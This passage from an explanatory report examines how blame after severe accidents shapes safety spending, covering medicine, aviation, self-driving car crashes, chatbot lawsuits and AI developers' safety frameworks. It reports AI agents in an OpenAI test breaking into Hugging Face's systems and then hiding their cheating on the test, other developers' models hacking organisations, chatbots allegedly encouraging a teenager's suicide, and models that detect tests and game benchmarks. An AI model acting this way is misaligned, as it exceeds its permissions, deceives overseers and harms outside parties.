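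Physicians did not change their prescribing significantly after a patient who was not taking warfarin had a stroke. They seem to have learned mainly from harm that followed something they had done, although a different decision might also have prevented the stroke. A similar pattern among AI developers could weaken safeguards. Developers hear about it when a filter blocks a nurse's urgent question about an overdose, and they may loosen the filter in response, but they may never learn that the lack of a filter helped someone cause harm.

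A single complication also affects decisions about childbirth. Manasvini Singh examined more than 86,000 births attended by 231 physicians and found that, after a complication, physicians were slightly more likely to choose the other method of delivery for their next patient. After complications with a caesarean, for example, they were 3.4 per cent more likely to switch to a vaginal delivery. One patient's complication has little to do with what the next patient needs, and Singh warned, according to UMass Amherst, that switching offers no guaranteed benefit. Li and Colby (2021), in *Physicians' flawed heuristics in the delivery room*, point out that physicians must combine complex and changing information, which makes a simple rule tempting.

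The effect is small, and neither group of researchers measured blame. The physicians may have feared a lawsuit, but they may also have felt guilty or remembered the last case more vividly. Research on defensive medicine, the tests and treatments that doctors order to protect themselves from lawsuits, bears more directly on liability. Michael Frakes and Jonathan Gruber (2019) studied the American military, whose active-duty soldiers cannot sue over negligent care in a military hospital, although their relatives can, as can anyone treated in a civilian hospital. They also used the closure of some military hospitals, which forced patients to go elsewhere. Immunity from lawsuits lowered spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent, without measurable harm to patients.

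This suggests that fear of liability led doctors to spend more without making patients much safer. Frakes and Gruber call the evidence suggestive, and their measures of health could have missed small benefits. A doctor can order a scan out of both caution and fear of being sued, so doctors did not necessarily see the extra tests as being for show, though their motives make no difference to a patient who gets a useless scan.

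Doctors get far more feedback than a developer gets from severe accidents, since an obstetrician may attend hundreds of births. Colleagues and expert witnesses can read the patient's file and judge the doctor's precautions against an accepted standard of care, which AI safety mostly lacks. Malpractice insurance usually pays the damages. A doctor's mistakes affect one patient at a time, while a developer that overreacts to a single failure changes its product for every user at once. That makes the overreaction more harmful, but it also means one good fix helps every user.

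### Hospitals that buy security tools

The closest real-world test of safety theatre comes from computer security. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) assembled records of more than 5,000 American hospitals and 938 data breaches between 2005 and 2013, and distinguished symbolic from substantive adopters of security technology. Notre Dame Business' *Medical Hacks* describes symbolic adopters as hospitals that use the technology because someone requires it or to improve their public image. Substantive adopters make it part of their culture.

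Hospitals with more security tools did not have fewer breaches overall. Angst explains in Mendoza College of Business' *Greater IT security does not equal fewer cyberattacks for hospitals, study shows* that symbolic adopters could not use the tools effectively to prevent breaches, and that substantive adopters took time to benefit. A customer or regulator who counted a hospital's security products would therefore have learned little about its risk.

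Emily Block, one of the researchers, told the University of Alberta (2018) that early adopters are more likely to have technical reasons, while later ones typically want legitimacy. Block thinks that looking secure deters attackers for a while, but that over the years adoption for show becomes less valuable and proper adoption more so. An outsider who judges quickly could therefore reward the wrong hospital, because one that adopts a new system properly may still suffer breaches while its staff learn to use it.

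The main weakness is that Angst and colleagues did not observe how hospital staff used the tools. They used a statistical model to sort hospitals into two groups with different patterns of breaches, and labelled one group symbolic because its hospitals tended, for example, to be smaller, older, for-profit and non-teaching. Such hospitals may have had more breaches for other reasons, such as fewer specialists or older computers. Better tools may also reveal breaches that a careless hospital would miss, which would make real security look less effective than it is.

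The research also doesn't show that blame for breaches caused the symbolic adoption. Hospitals faced legal requirements and pressure to match their competitors, whether or not they had suffered a breach. The evidence supports one part of the theatre hypothesis, which is that organisations under outside pressure can buy security measures that provide little protection. The research did not test whether a more severe breach would have led hospitals to buy more such measures or to use them properly.

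Even with these limits, hospital security resembles AI development more closely than disaster policy or medicine does. Outsiders can see that a company has bought a tool or published a policy, but not whether its staff follow it. Attackers adapt, as do people who misuse AI systems. Patients bear much of the harm when their records leak. The 938 breaches amount to roughly one per 50 hospitals each year, so a typical symbolic adopter could go a decade without one. Researchers can still learn from the total, but they have no such data for an AI catastrophe that has never happened.

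### Why aviation became safer

Commercial aviation shows that risk can fall in a field where accidents are severe and draw intense public attention. According to Fortune (2025), Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra calculated that the risk of dying per passenger boarding fell from one in 350,000 between 1968 and 1977 to one in 7.9 million between 2008 and 2017, and to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022. That is a 39-fold improvement, with the risk roughly halving every decade.

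Part of the difference is who investigates. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board looks for the causes of a crash, while a separate agency, the Federal Aviation Administration, regulates the airlines. By law, people suing for damages cannot use the Board's conclusions about the cause as evidence. Investigators can therefore focus on preventing future crashes without also deciding who is liable. A crash still leads to blame and lawsuits, but the technical lessons do not depend on how a jury reacts to the number of deaths.

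Aviation also collects warnings from flights on which nobody was hurt. Pilots can report dangerous incidents confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The regulator generally does not fine or suspend a pilot for an accidental violation if the pilot reported it promptly. This reverses the usual incentive to keep quiet about a near miss. Protection may also help pilots learn from incidents. In flight simulator experiments and an analysis of NASA's incident reports, pilots who had to answer to supervisors in their organisation were less likely to consider what they could have done better, and so learned less.

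Even so, airlines don't learn from every near miss. Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, in research presented by Georgetown University's McDonough School of Business, studied American airlines between 1990 and 2007. Airlines improved after accidents, including those of other airlines, and after near misses in which the danger was obvious. They did not improve after near misses without a clear sign of serious danger. A reporting system can collect these incidents, but people still have to work out which ones could have ended in a crash.

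The falling death rate doesn't show how much of the improvement came from investigations and reporting. Aircraft, navigation and pilot training improved over the same decades, and regulators could force airlines to adopt the fixes that investigators recommended. Airlines also had unusually strong reasons to prevent crashes, because their pilots are on board, their passengers can choose another airline, and a crash destroys an expensive aircraft. An AI failure may hurt people who never bought the product.

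AI developers can collect far more data on small failures than airlines can, because an AI agent can repeat the same task millions of times. Independent investigators could use that data if developers shared it. Aviation's history is less encouraging for the largest risks. Flying became safer through lessons from many separate crashes, each of which left the industry and its investigators able to continue. An AI disaster large enough to destroy the company or the courts would leave no such opportunity to learn and try again.

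## Real AI accidents and lawsuits: who was blamed and what changed

AI companies have shorter accident records than airlines, but investigators and courts have documented a few AI failures in enough detail to show what went wrong, who was blamed when the harm was real, and whether the developer then dealt with the cause.

### Uber's test car in Arizona, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. Rafaela Vasquez, the backup driver, was supposed to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but looked up only about a second before the impact.

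The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the accident in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. Its software classified her first as a vehicle and later as an unknown object and a bicyclist, and never predicted her path. It detected the danger 1.2 seconds before the impact, too late to avoid the collision, and Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking would only make a collision less severe. Uber had also set the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving.

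Some of Uber's earlier decisions had made such a crash more likely. In autumn 2017, it cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, which allowed it to run more cars. It filmed its drivers but rarely checked the footage. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking its phone rules, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Drivers told investigators they routinely met jaywalking pedestrians, yet the software did not account for people trying to cross outside a crosswalk.

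The NTSB gave Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight, Herzberg's decision to cross there and Arizona's weak supervision of testing as contributing factors. But only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In 2019, a prosecutor found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Wamsley, 2019, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). Law professor Bryant Walker Smith told Wamsley that this did not exonerate the company. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash.

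Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. She pleaded guilty to endangerment more than five years after the crash and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023). Her lawyer argued that Uber should share the blame because it had put her in the car without a second employee.

This resembles Elish's moral crumple zone, in which the nearest human takes the blame for a system's failure. But the NTSB also found that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. The driver and the company were both at fault, but prosecutors charged only the driver.

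Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash, a week before Arizona's governor suspended its permission. It resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a camera system sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. The Volvo's own emergency braking stayed on. Uber's software now accounted for jaywalking pedestrians and braked even when it could only make a collision less severe. Uber also created a separate safety department.

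Uber then simulated the original crash with the newer software, which recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away and braked in time to avoid her. Uber ran this test itself, but the result is plausible because a car travelling at 45 mph can stop within about 30 metres if it brakes hard.

These changes dealt with most of the causes the NTSB had identified, so they reduced risk. The effect of the public safety report that Uber issued in November 2018 is less clear. Such reports were voluntary, the NTSB considered the federal process for assessing them inadequate, and a company could have published one without changing its cars.

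Uber's fatal crash supports the idea that severe harm triggers safety spending. Uber already knew that its drivers used their phones and could have learned that its software did not account for jaywalkers, but it disciplined individual drivers and left the system unchanged until someone died. The crash also brought new information and scrutiny from investigators, so blame was not the only pressure on Uber.

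### Cruise's robotaxi in San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi ran over her and stopped. Its software did not detect that she was underneath, so it tried to pull over and dragged her more than 20 feet, leaving her critically injured.

Cruise's report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, left out the dragging. According to *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California, Cruise employees tried to show regulators a video the morning after the crash, but the part with the dragging did not play. They handed over the full video later that day, but the company did not correct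 its written account, even in another report ten days after the crash.

Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine, run a compliance programme and report to prosecutors every year for three years. The employees it held responsible lost their jobs. NHTSA separately fined the company $1.5m for incomplete reporting, according to Fortune (2024). The $2m in fines were for what Cruise had told the government, not for the crash itself. California withdrew Cruise's licence because the cars were a danger to the public, which probably cost the company much more than the fines. Cruise also stopped its driverless service nationwide, and Fortune wrote that the collision had "derailed" General Motors' plans for self-driving cars.

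Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November 2023 to correct the software that made cars pull over after a collision. Driverless cars would get the new version before returning to service. According to Fox Business' *Cruise recalling 950 driverless cars after pedestrian crash*, the company estimated that, without the update, a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could have happened once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. If all 950 cars had driven 100 miles a day, that would be once every three and a half months to three years, so the fault would be easy to miss in testing but likely to appear in service.

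The recall fixed the cause of the dragging, but NHTSA had also noted two reported crashes involving pedestrians and two public reports of Cruise cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. Cruise said the recall covered what a car does after a collision, so it did not address how the cars behaved around pedestrians before one.

Companies that expect blame have a reason to disclose less about their failures. The fines made withholding information more expensive, so they may improve safety in a way that a penalty for the crash could not. The duty to report accurately did not depend on the injuries, but prosecutors would probably have taken less interest in an omitted detail if the pedestrian had not been seriously hurt.

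### The verdict against Tesla, 2025

In April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, was on, and McGee was bending down to look for a phone he had dropped, according to Insurance Journal (2026). The car hit a parked vehicle, killed 22-year-old Naibel Benavides and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

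In August 2025, a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent at fault for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay about $43m in compensation and $200m in punitive damages, as the Chinese news site 快科技 reported in *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡* (2026). Tesla blames the driver's error, not the car's design, according to CBT News' *Tesla appeals $242.5M wrongful death verdict over Autopilot crash*.

The split resembles the results of the shared-control experiments, in which people blamed a human more than a machine when both had made mistakes. It did not protect Tesla much, because the punitive damages applied to Tesla alone and made up 82 per cent of its bill. A developer therefore cannot count on a careless user to keep its costs low. The Washington Legal Foundation, in *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026), argues that the punitive damages were a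 mistake because the jury found the driver mainly responsible and because Tesla had done nothing that deserved punishment.

The trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused in February 2026 to overturn the verdict and wrote that the evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court. In July 2026, the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked that court to cancel the verdict or limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. That limit would reduce what Tesla owes from $243m to about $172m. Without any punitive damages, it would owe $43m.

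Tesla's legal response is easier to trace than any technical one. IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解* (2026) reports that Tesla has settled pending cases more quickly since the verdict. In September 2026 it settled a suit over a Model S that hit a fire engine in California at about 70 mph with Autopilot on, killing the driver and seriously injuring his brother. The judge had found the name "Autopilot" misleading and allowed a fraudulent misrepresentation claim to continue. IT之家 puts the total claims against Tesla over its driver-assistance systems at up to $14.5bn.

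The cost of a settlement may persuade a company to pay for a safety fix, but the terms are secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether it did. It is also hard to know what the Miami verdict changed, because it came more than six years after the crash. Tesla updates its cars' software over the internet, so the version on trial was long out of date.

### Chatbots, suicide and violence

Lawsuits over chatbots concern conversations that lasted weeks or months, which makes it harder to separate the chatbot's part in the harm from the user's. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged him when it should have directed him to help. OpenAI denied responsibility and argued in court that Adam's misuse of the product contributed to his death, which will put part of the blame on him if jurors agree.

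Families also sued Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, over harm to teenagers, including the suicide of a 14-year-old boy. The company settled, so no jury decided whether its product had caused the harm. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports more than 20 suits pending against OpenAI as of June 2026. By then, courts had rejected chatbot companies' attempts to rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields technology companies from liability for what other people post on their platforms.

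On 1 June 2026, Florida became the first American state to sue OpenAI. According to Stan, the state alleges that ChatGPT is dangerous and blames it for users' suicides and for a part in mass shootings. Florida also wants to hold the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. In a separate suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI has argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

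That defence depends on foreseeability, the issue most prone to hindsight bias. If a million users had conversations with similar warning signs and ten of them later attacked someone, a company that reported every such user would be wrong 999,990 times. A juror who reads only one attacker's conversation, and already knows about the attack, will find it hard to imagine all the similar conversations that no attack followed. But if the company's own systems had marked that user as far more dangerous than the rest, the juror would be right to reject the defence.

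Both companies introduced protections for young users. In September 2025, OpenAI launched parental controls, which let parents link their account to a teenager's, limit its use and receive an alert if the system detects signs of acute distress. Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025.

Character.AI's measure removes the alleged cause for the users it covers, provided that the company can tell who is under 18. OpenAI's controls help only if a parent sets them up and the teenager uses the linked account. Linked accounts also get stricter limits on content such as graphic material and violent role-play. But these limits do not directly address a weakness OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025, that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. Making the safeguards more reliable there would protect adults too,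 but parents and journalists would find the improvement much harder to see than a new settings page. An alert to a parent could still save a life, but OpenAI's most visible response was not the one that most directly addressed the alleged fault.

### The Hugging Face incident, 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents it was testing had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. Chris Painter, president of the evaluation organisation METR, told a Senate hearing that OpenAI had started about 10,000 agents for a cybersecurity test and that about 700 had taken part in the break-in. Painter also said that agents had cheated on the test and spent days trying to hide it (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). No deaths were reported.

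OpenAI nevertheless faced a congressional inquiry and a lawsuit. Reuters' *OpenAI Faces US Senate Probe into Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley opened the inquiry in September with a letter calling the company "reckless" for continuing the test after detecting rogue behaviour. Later that month, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's computer-access law. The group wants a court order barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and has not asked for damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit" but accepted that the incident was serious.

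Criminal charges look unlikely. The main federal hacking law requires proof that someone intended the unauthorised access, and nobody at OpenAI had told the agents to break in, as Johnson (2026) explains in *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*. Kash Patel, the FBI's director, suggested that the bureau would focus on people who build models to commit crimes, according to ABC News' *Autonomous AI hacks raise thorny questions of legal accountability* (2026).

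OpenAI has since extended its internal monitoring and given outside assessors more access. Monitoring can address the failure Hawley criticised only if someone stops a test when the monitor raises an alarm.

The incident shows that harm need not be severe to draw blame, but more harm may still bring more blame and cost a company more. A jury awarded $243m over a crash that killed one person, whereas the suit over Hugging Face asks for no money.

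Several features other than the damage may explain the strong reaction. Breaking into someone else's computers violates a rule that everyone understands, and participants in the blame experiments focused on whoever had broken a rule. Hawley complained mainly about OpenAI's conduct during the test. Witnesses also treated the incident as a sign of worse to come. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo Research, told the senators, "These are our warning shots." Research on near misses suggests that incidents that look like narrow escapes alarm people.

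Anthropic also disclosed that its models had hacked three organisations during tests, and Meta and Google each reported a similar incident. Hawley's letter and the California suit concerned OpenAI, which had disclosed its incident first. OpenAI may have drawn these responses because its test was larger, its conduct was worse, or its critics had more time, but four companies are too few to tell these explanations apart.

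Blaming developers for failures that cause no severe harm could encourage them to fix faults early, more than blaming them for disasters does. It could also discourage them from disclosing failures, since the public learned of these incidents because the companies disclosed them. At the hearing, Senator Andy Kim worried that many such incidents may never become public. AI developers have no equivalent of the protection that airline pilots get for reporting promptly.

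Past incidents may also count against a developer. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer whom Johnson interviewed, argues that only the first company to have such an incident could plausibly claim not to have known its agents were capable of it. If courts agree, each disclosed near miss will make the next failure more legally foreseeable, even if the near miss had no consequences at the time. Developers would then have a reason to study one another's near misses, as airlines study one another's accidents.

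### Gaps in the evidence

These cases are a poor sample of AI failures, since most are known because someone died or was seriously injured. Suppose a fault causes 1,000 failures, ten of them fatal, and that eight of the fatal failures and two of the 990 harmless ones lead to lawsuits. Measuring how severity affects blame requires the share of each kind that led to a lawsuit, which is 80 per cent for fatal failures and 0.2 per cent for harmless ones. Those shares cannot be calculated from a list of the ten lawsuits, because it omits the failures that nobody sued over. Public databases of AI incidents have a similar weakness because they rely heavily on news reports.

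Settlements remove much of the remaining evidence. Uber, Character.AI and Tesla all settled claims, so no court ruled on whether they had been careless in those cases. When the sums are secret, other developers also cannot find out how much a failure cost, so they learn less from it than the company that paid.

There is also no comparison group. Uber would presumably have improved its software without the crash, and OpenAI might have introduced parental controls without the Raines' lawsuit. Blame plausibly sped up these changes, given the order of events, and the death clearly led Uber to halt testing. To estimate how much difference blame made, researchers would need to compare similar companies with similar faults, some of which had avoided serious harm by luck.

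Share prices could help with one part of the problem, because investors react within days, long before any verdict. Researchers could measure how much a company's share price fell after an incident, adjust for the movement of the whole market, and test whether the loss grows with the harm. The method does not suit the road accidents here very well, because Uber's shares were not yet publicly traded in March 2018 and Cruise was a small part of General Motors. Even a good estimate would show only what investors expected the incident to cost, not whether the company reduced the risk.

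### New liability rules

Lawmakers have also responded to AI failures. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026. People can claim for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of data they do not use for work. They have to show that the product was defective and caused the harm, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

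A court can order a company to disclose evidence and can presume that its product was defective if it refuses, so developers gain less by keeping test results secret. A manufacturer owes the victim full compensation even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so blaming a careless user would not reduce what it owes when another person was hurt. The victim's own carelessness can reduce the amount, which matters for chatbots because the user is often the victim.

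In the invented hospital case, patients whose health suffered from the cancelled operations could claim under the directive. The hospital could not, because only individuals can claim and the lost records were professional data. Manufacturers can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless a member state has removed this defence. Judges would then have to estimate what was knowable before the accident, and hindsight bias can affect that estimate even though liability is not supposed to depend on fault.

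Colorado's rule is narrower, covering only discrimination claims over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. The state's 2026 law, which replaced its earlier AI Act, divides liability between developers and deployers according to their relative fault, as Nguyen and colleagues describe. A developer can therefore gain by reducing the risk or by documenting the deployer's mistakes. The mock-juror experiment on blame leakage did not test how developers choose between the two.

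Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, wants a law that would impose heavy fines, payments to victims and outside monitors on companies whose chatbots take part in crimes, according to Law360's *Fla. AG Pushes Liability For Chatbots' Role In Crimes*. But he also signed the request to cancel the verdict against Tesla, partly on the ground that excessive punitive damages hold back useful innovation. A state bill to restrict punitive damages against makers of driver-assistance systems stalled in the senate in March 2026. People died in the events behind both campaigns, so severity alone does not explain how officials treat a company.

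In September 2025, Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, which would let people sue over harm from AI systems under a federal product liability law. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has told lawmakers that he opposes a liability exemption that he said AI companies were asking for. At the hearing on Hugging Face, Hawley summarised his view as "if you break it, you pay for it".

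Georgetown law professor Paul Ohm argued at the same hearing that Congress should consider strict liability for accidents in which AI agents injure or kill people or damage critical infrastructure, Liu reports. That rule would probably not have covered the Hugging Face break-in that prompted the hearing, so a developer whose agents did the same thing again would still face the current, uncertain laws.

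## What AI developers spend, publish and let others check

Most safety work at AI companies happens without an accident or a lawsuit, and outsiders see only part of it. Three tests help to tell risk reduction from safety theatre:

- Would the measure have changed the chance or the size of the harm?
- Can an outsider verify that the developer has carried it out?
- Does the developer lose something by it, such as money, time, sales or secrecy?

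Outsiders usually cannot measure how much a safety measure reduces harm, so its cost and whether they can verify it matter as evidence. An expensive measure is some evidence of real effort, because a developer that only wants to look careful will tend to choose something cheap and easy to show. But cost does not prove effort or determine how well a measure works. In the example of projects A and B, the published framework that barely reduced risk cost as much as the hidden rewrite that worked. A simple security control can be both cheap and effective.

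The table applies the tests to developers' usual measures. In a safety framework, a developer sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and describes what it will do if a model crosses them. In a system card, a developer reports a model's abilities and risks when it releases the model.

| Measure | Effect on harm | Can outsiders verify it? | Cost to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Depends on whether the developer follows it | The text, but rarely the compliance | Low if the developer can rewrite it |
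| System card | Can stop a bad release, but misses accidents during development | Partly | Usually low |
| Benchmark score | None by itself | Yes, if the test is public | Low |
| Alignment research | Possibly large, but uncertain | Yes, if published | High, and rivals benefit too |
| Incident report | Helps to prevent a repeat | Only the incidents reported | Embarrassment and legal risk |
| Outside evaluators with inside access | Depends on whether the developer acts on their findings | The evaluators can, others much less | Loss of secrecy and control |

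### Spending

Leading developers do not regularly publish what share of their staff, money or computing power goes to safety. The best-known figure comes from a promise OpenAI made in July 2023 to devote a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to research on controlling AI systems smarter than people. OpenAI disbanded the team in charge in May 2024, and people familiar with the team told Fortune it had never received the promised share. Keeping the promise would have been expensive, but outsiders had no way to check whether OpenAI was doing so.

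Published figures would also be hard to compare because they could include work that customers would pay for anyway, such as training a chatbot to follow instructions, which makes it safer. Suppose a company with 5,000 employees says that 500 of them work on safety. If 400 of them work on features that customers demand, only the other 100, or 2 per cent of the staff, do safety work that the company would not otherwise need to sell its product.

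Economic theory suggests that developers spend too little on safety research. Trout points out that this research has large upfront costs, its benefits spill over to rivals, and a serious accident at one company would damage the whole industry's reputation. Suppose a new technique costs $50m and would save five developers $40m each. Together they would save $200m, but none would pay for it alone. Blaming one company after an accident does not solve this problem, because the company would still pay the full cost of research that also protects its rivals.

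No study appears to link developers' safety spending to the blame they received for past failures. Such a study would need yearly spending figures from several companies before and after incidents, and would have to account for industry growth. As long as companies keep those figures private, researchers can test the link only by looking at what the companies visibly do.

### Ratings by outsiders

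The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of AI, asked developers which outsiders had tested their models. OpenAI named the American and British AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs, and said the testers had received early versions of its o3 model as well as the final candidates. The institute uses such answers and public documents in its AI Safety Index, in which a panel of experts grades each company. The institute published two editions of the index in 2025.

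| Developer | July 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C− | C |
| xAI | D | D |
| Meta | D | D |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | D |
| Alibaba | not graded | D− |

In both editions, no company scored better than a D for its plans to prevent AI from causing a catastrophe. The grades are useful for comparing what companies disclose, but a company can improve its grade by publishing more without becoming safer. They also give little indication of which companies will have accidents. By autumn 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta had all disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems during tests, and their latest grades in 2025 ranged from C+ to D. But four cases are weak evidence, and a company that looks harder for incidents will find more of them.

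The *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign website from 2026, is more openly hostile. It assesses whether OpenAI has kept the agreement with California's attorney general that let it restructure in 2025. OpenAI had to appoint one more director to the board of its nonprofit foundation who was not also a director of the company. In September 2026 it chose Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and two of the foundation's 11 directors now sit only on its board. The website suggests that the appointment was a public relations move because it came soon after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI had to appoint somebody anyway, since the legal deadline was about six weeks away, but the break-in may have influenced the timing and the choice of a safety researcher.

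### Whether companies keep their own rules

At a 2024 summit in Seoul, 16 companies promised governments that they would set limits on the risks of their most advanced models. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, checked those promises in February 2025 and concluded that companies had fallen short. In 2025, 12 companies published or updated safety frameworks, according to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026).

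The Midas Project later tracked whether companies followed the frameworks. Gallagher, in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, describes cases from four developers:

- xAI said that it would not deploy a model that lied more than half of the time on a test called MASK. A week later, it released a coding model that scored 71.9 per cent and said that the limit did not apply to a coding model. Another model later scored 49 per cent.
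- Google promised new safety evaluations whenever an update brought a material increase in performance. In February 2026, it released a version of Gemini that scored 84.6 per cent on a reasoning test, compared with 31.1 per cent for the model before it. Google first said that the older model's evaluations covered the update, then that it had run additional ones.
- OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity risk, without safeguards that its framework seemed to require.
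- Anthropic dropped its central promise to pause development if it could not meet its own safety thresholds.

In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI told Fortune its framework required the extra safeguards only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous and that it relied on indirect tests because it had no definitive way to measure this ability. Even if OpenAI read its own rule correctly, it decided what the rule meant when it already had a model to release.

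In May 2026, OpenAI published a framework promising to give each new model a risk tier from one to three in four categories, including loss of control. It then released several models without assigning the tiers, and in September the Midas Project made a new accusation against it (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). OpenAI said it was "confident" it had complied with California's AI safety law and that an older document, its Preparedness Framework, remained the basis of its safety work. But according to the Midas Project, the older document does not assess the risk of losing control of a model, and by September OpenAI's own agents had shown that the risk was real.

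The Midas Project campaigns against weak safety practices and lists only commitments that companies broke or weakened. Its list therefore cannot show how often companies keep their commitments. The list also does not link any of the four cases to actual harm, so some of the broken commitments may have had no effect on risk. The cases do show that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company has complied until after the release, and sometimes not even then.

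Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has required large developers to publish a framework and follow it. The maximum fine is $1m per violation. Gallagher notes that OpenAI was valued at $730bn, so a maximum fine would be to OpenAI what 14 cents is to a person with $100,000. The law leaves the content of the framework mostly to the company, so a company takes less legal risk by promising little. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much less detailed document to comply with it and kept its existing policy voluntary.

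Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy, gives one reason for dropping the promise to pause: it had created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", because finding a dangerous ability would have meant stopping while competitors carried on. Karnofsky does not think that Anthropic misjudged its models as a result, but his argument is still a serious objection to judging a company's sincerity by how much its promises would require it to give up. A promise that requires a large sacrifice gives a company a reason to avoid discovering that it applies. A company without such a promise can more easily be honest about its tests, though this reduces risk only if it acts on the results.

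Gallagher thinks independent audits would not be enough, because a company that writes its own rules can make them easy to pass. She would prefer outside experts to write the standards under government supervision, as they do for financial accounts. Dean Ball, whose view she also describes, thinks the technology changes too quickly for legislators to define the best standards, and he sees SB 53's flexibility as a strength. They disagree mainly about whether anyone knows enough yet to write good standards.

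### Benchmarks and what they measure

Developers also report scores on safety benchmarks, which are standard tests of qualities such as honesty. In the 2024 *Safetywashing* study, Ren and colleagues examined whether these scores measure safety or just general capability. They calculated a general capability score for each of several dozen language models from tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning, then compared it with the model's results on safety benchmarks. Scores on many of the benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, closely tracked general capability. So did the amount of computing power used in training.

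A developer can present ordinary progress as safety work. Suppose its new model scores 80 on a safety benchmark and its old one scored 60. If other companies' models with the same general ability score 78 on average, the developer's safety work explains about two of the 20 points. The new model may be safer in the way the benchmark measures, but most of the improvement would have come without any safety work.

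Some of the same researchers later helped to create MASK, the honesty test that xAI used for its limit. MASK first elicits a model's beliefs and then tests whether its answers contradict them under pressure, so greater knowledge alone does not improve the score. This solves much of the problem with TruthfulQA, but xAI still released a model that failed MASK. The later score of 49 per cent, just inside the limit, could mean that xAI had made its model more honest or had trained it to do well on the test.

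Outsiders find it increasingly hard to tell those explanations apart. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognise when they are being tested and exploit loopholes in the tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that it is hard to tell whether a company's training simply taught its models to game the alignment benchmarks the company reports.

### Testing a model before release

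OpenAI says it has supported outside experts' testing of its models before release since GPT-4, and for GPT-5 these tests covered abilities such as planning laboratory work, deception and hacking. But the AI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during OpenAI's own testing. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem, because it arose much earlier in development. Even an accurate and thorough system card might not have changed the chance of the break-in.

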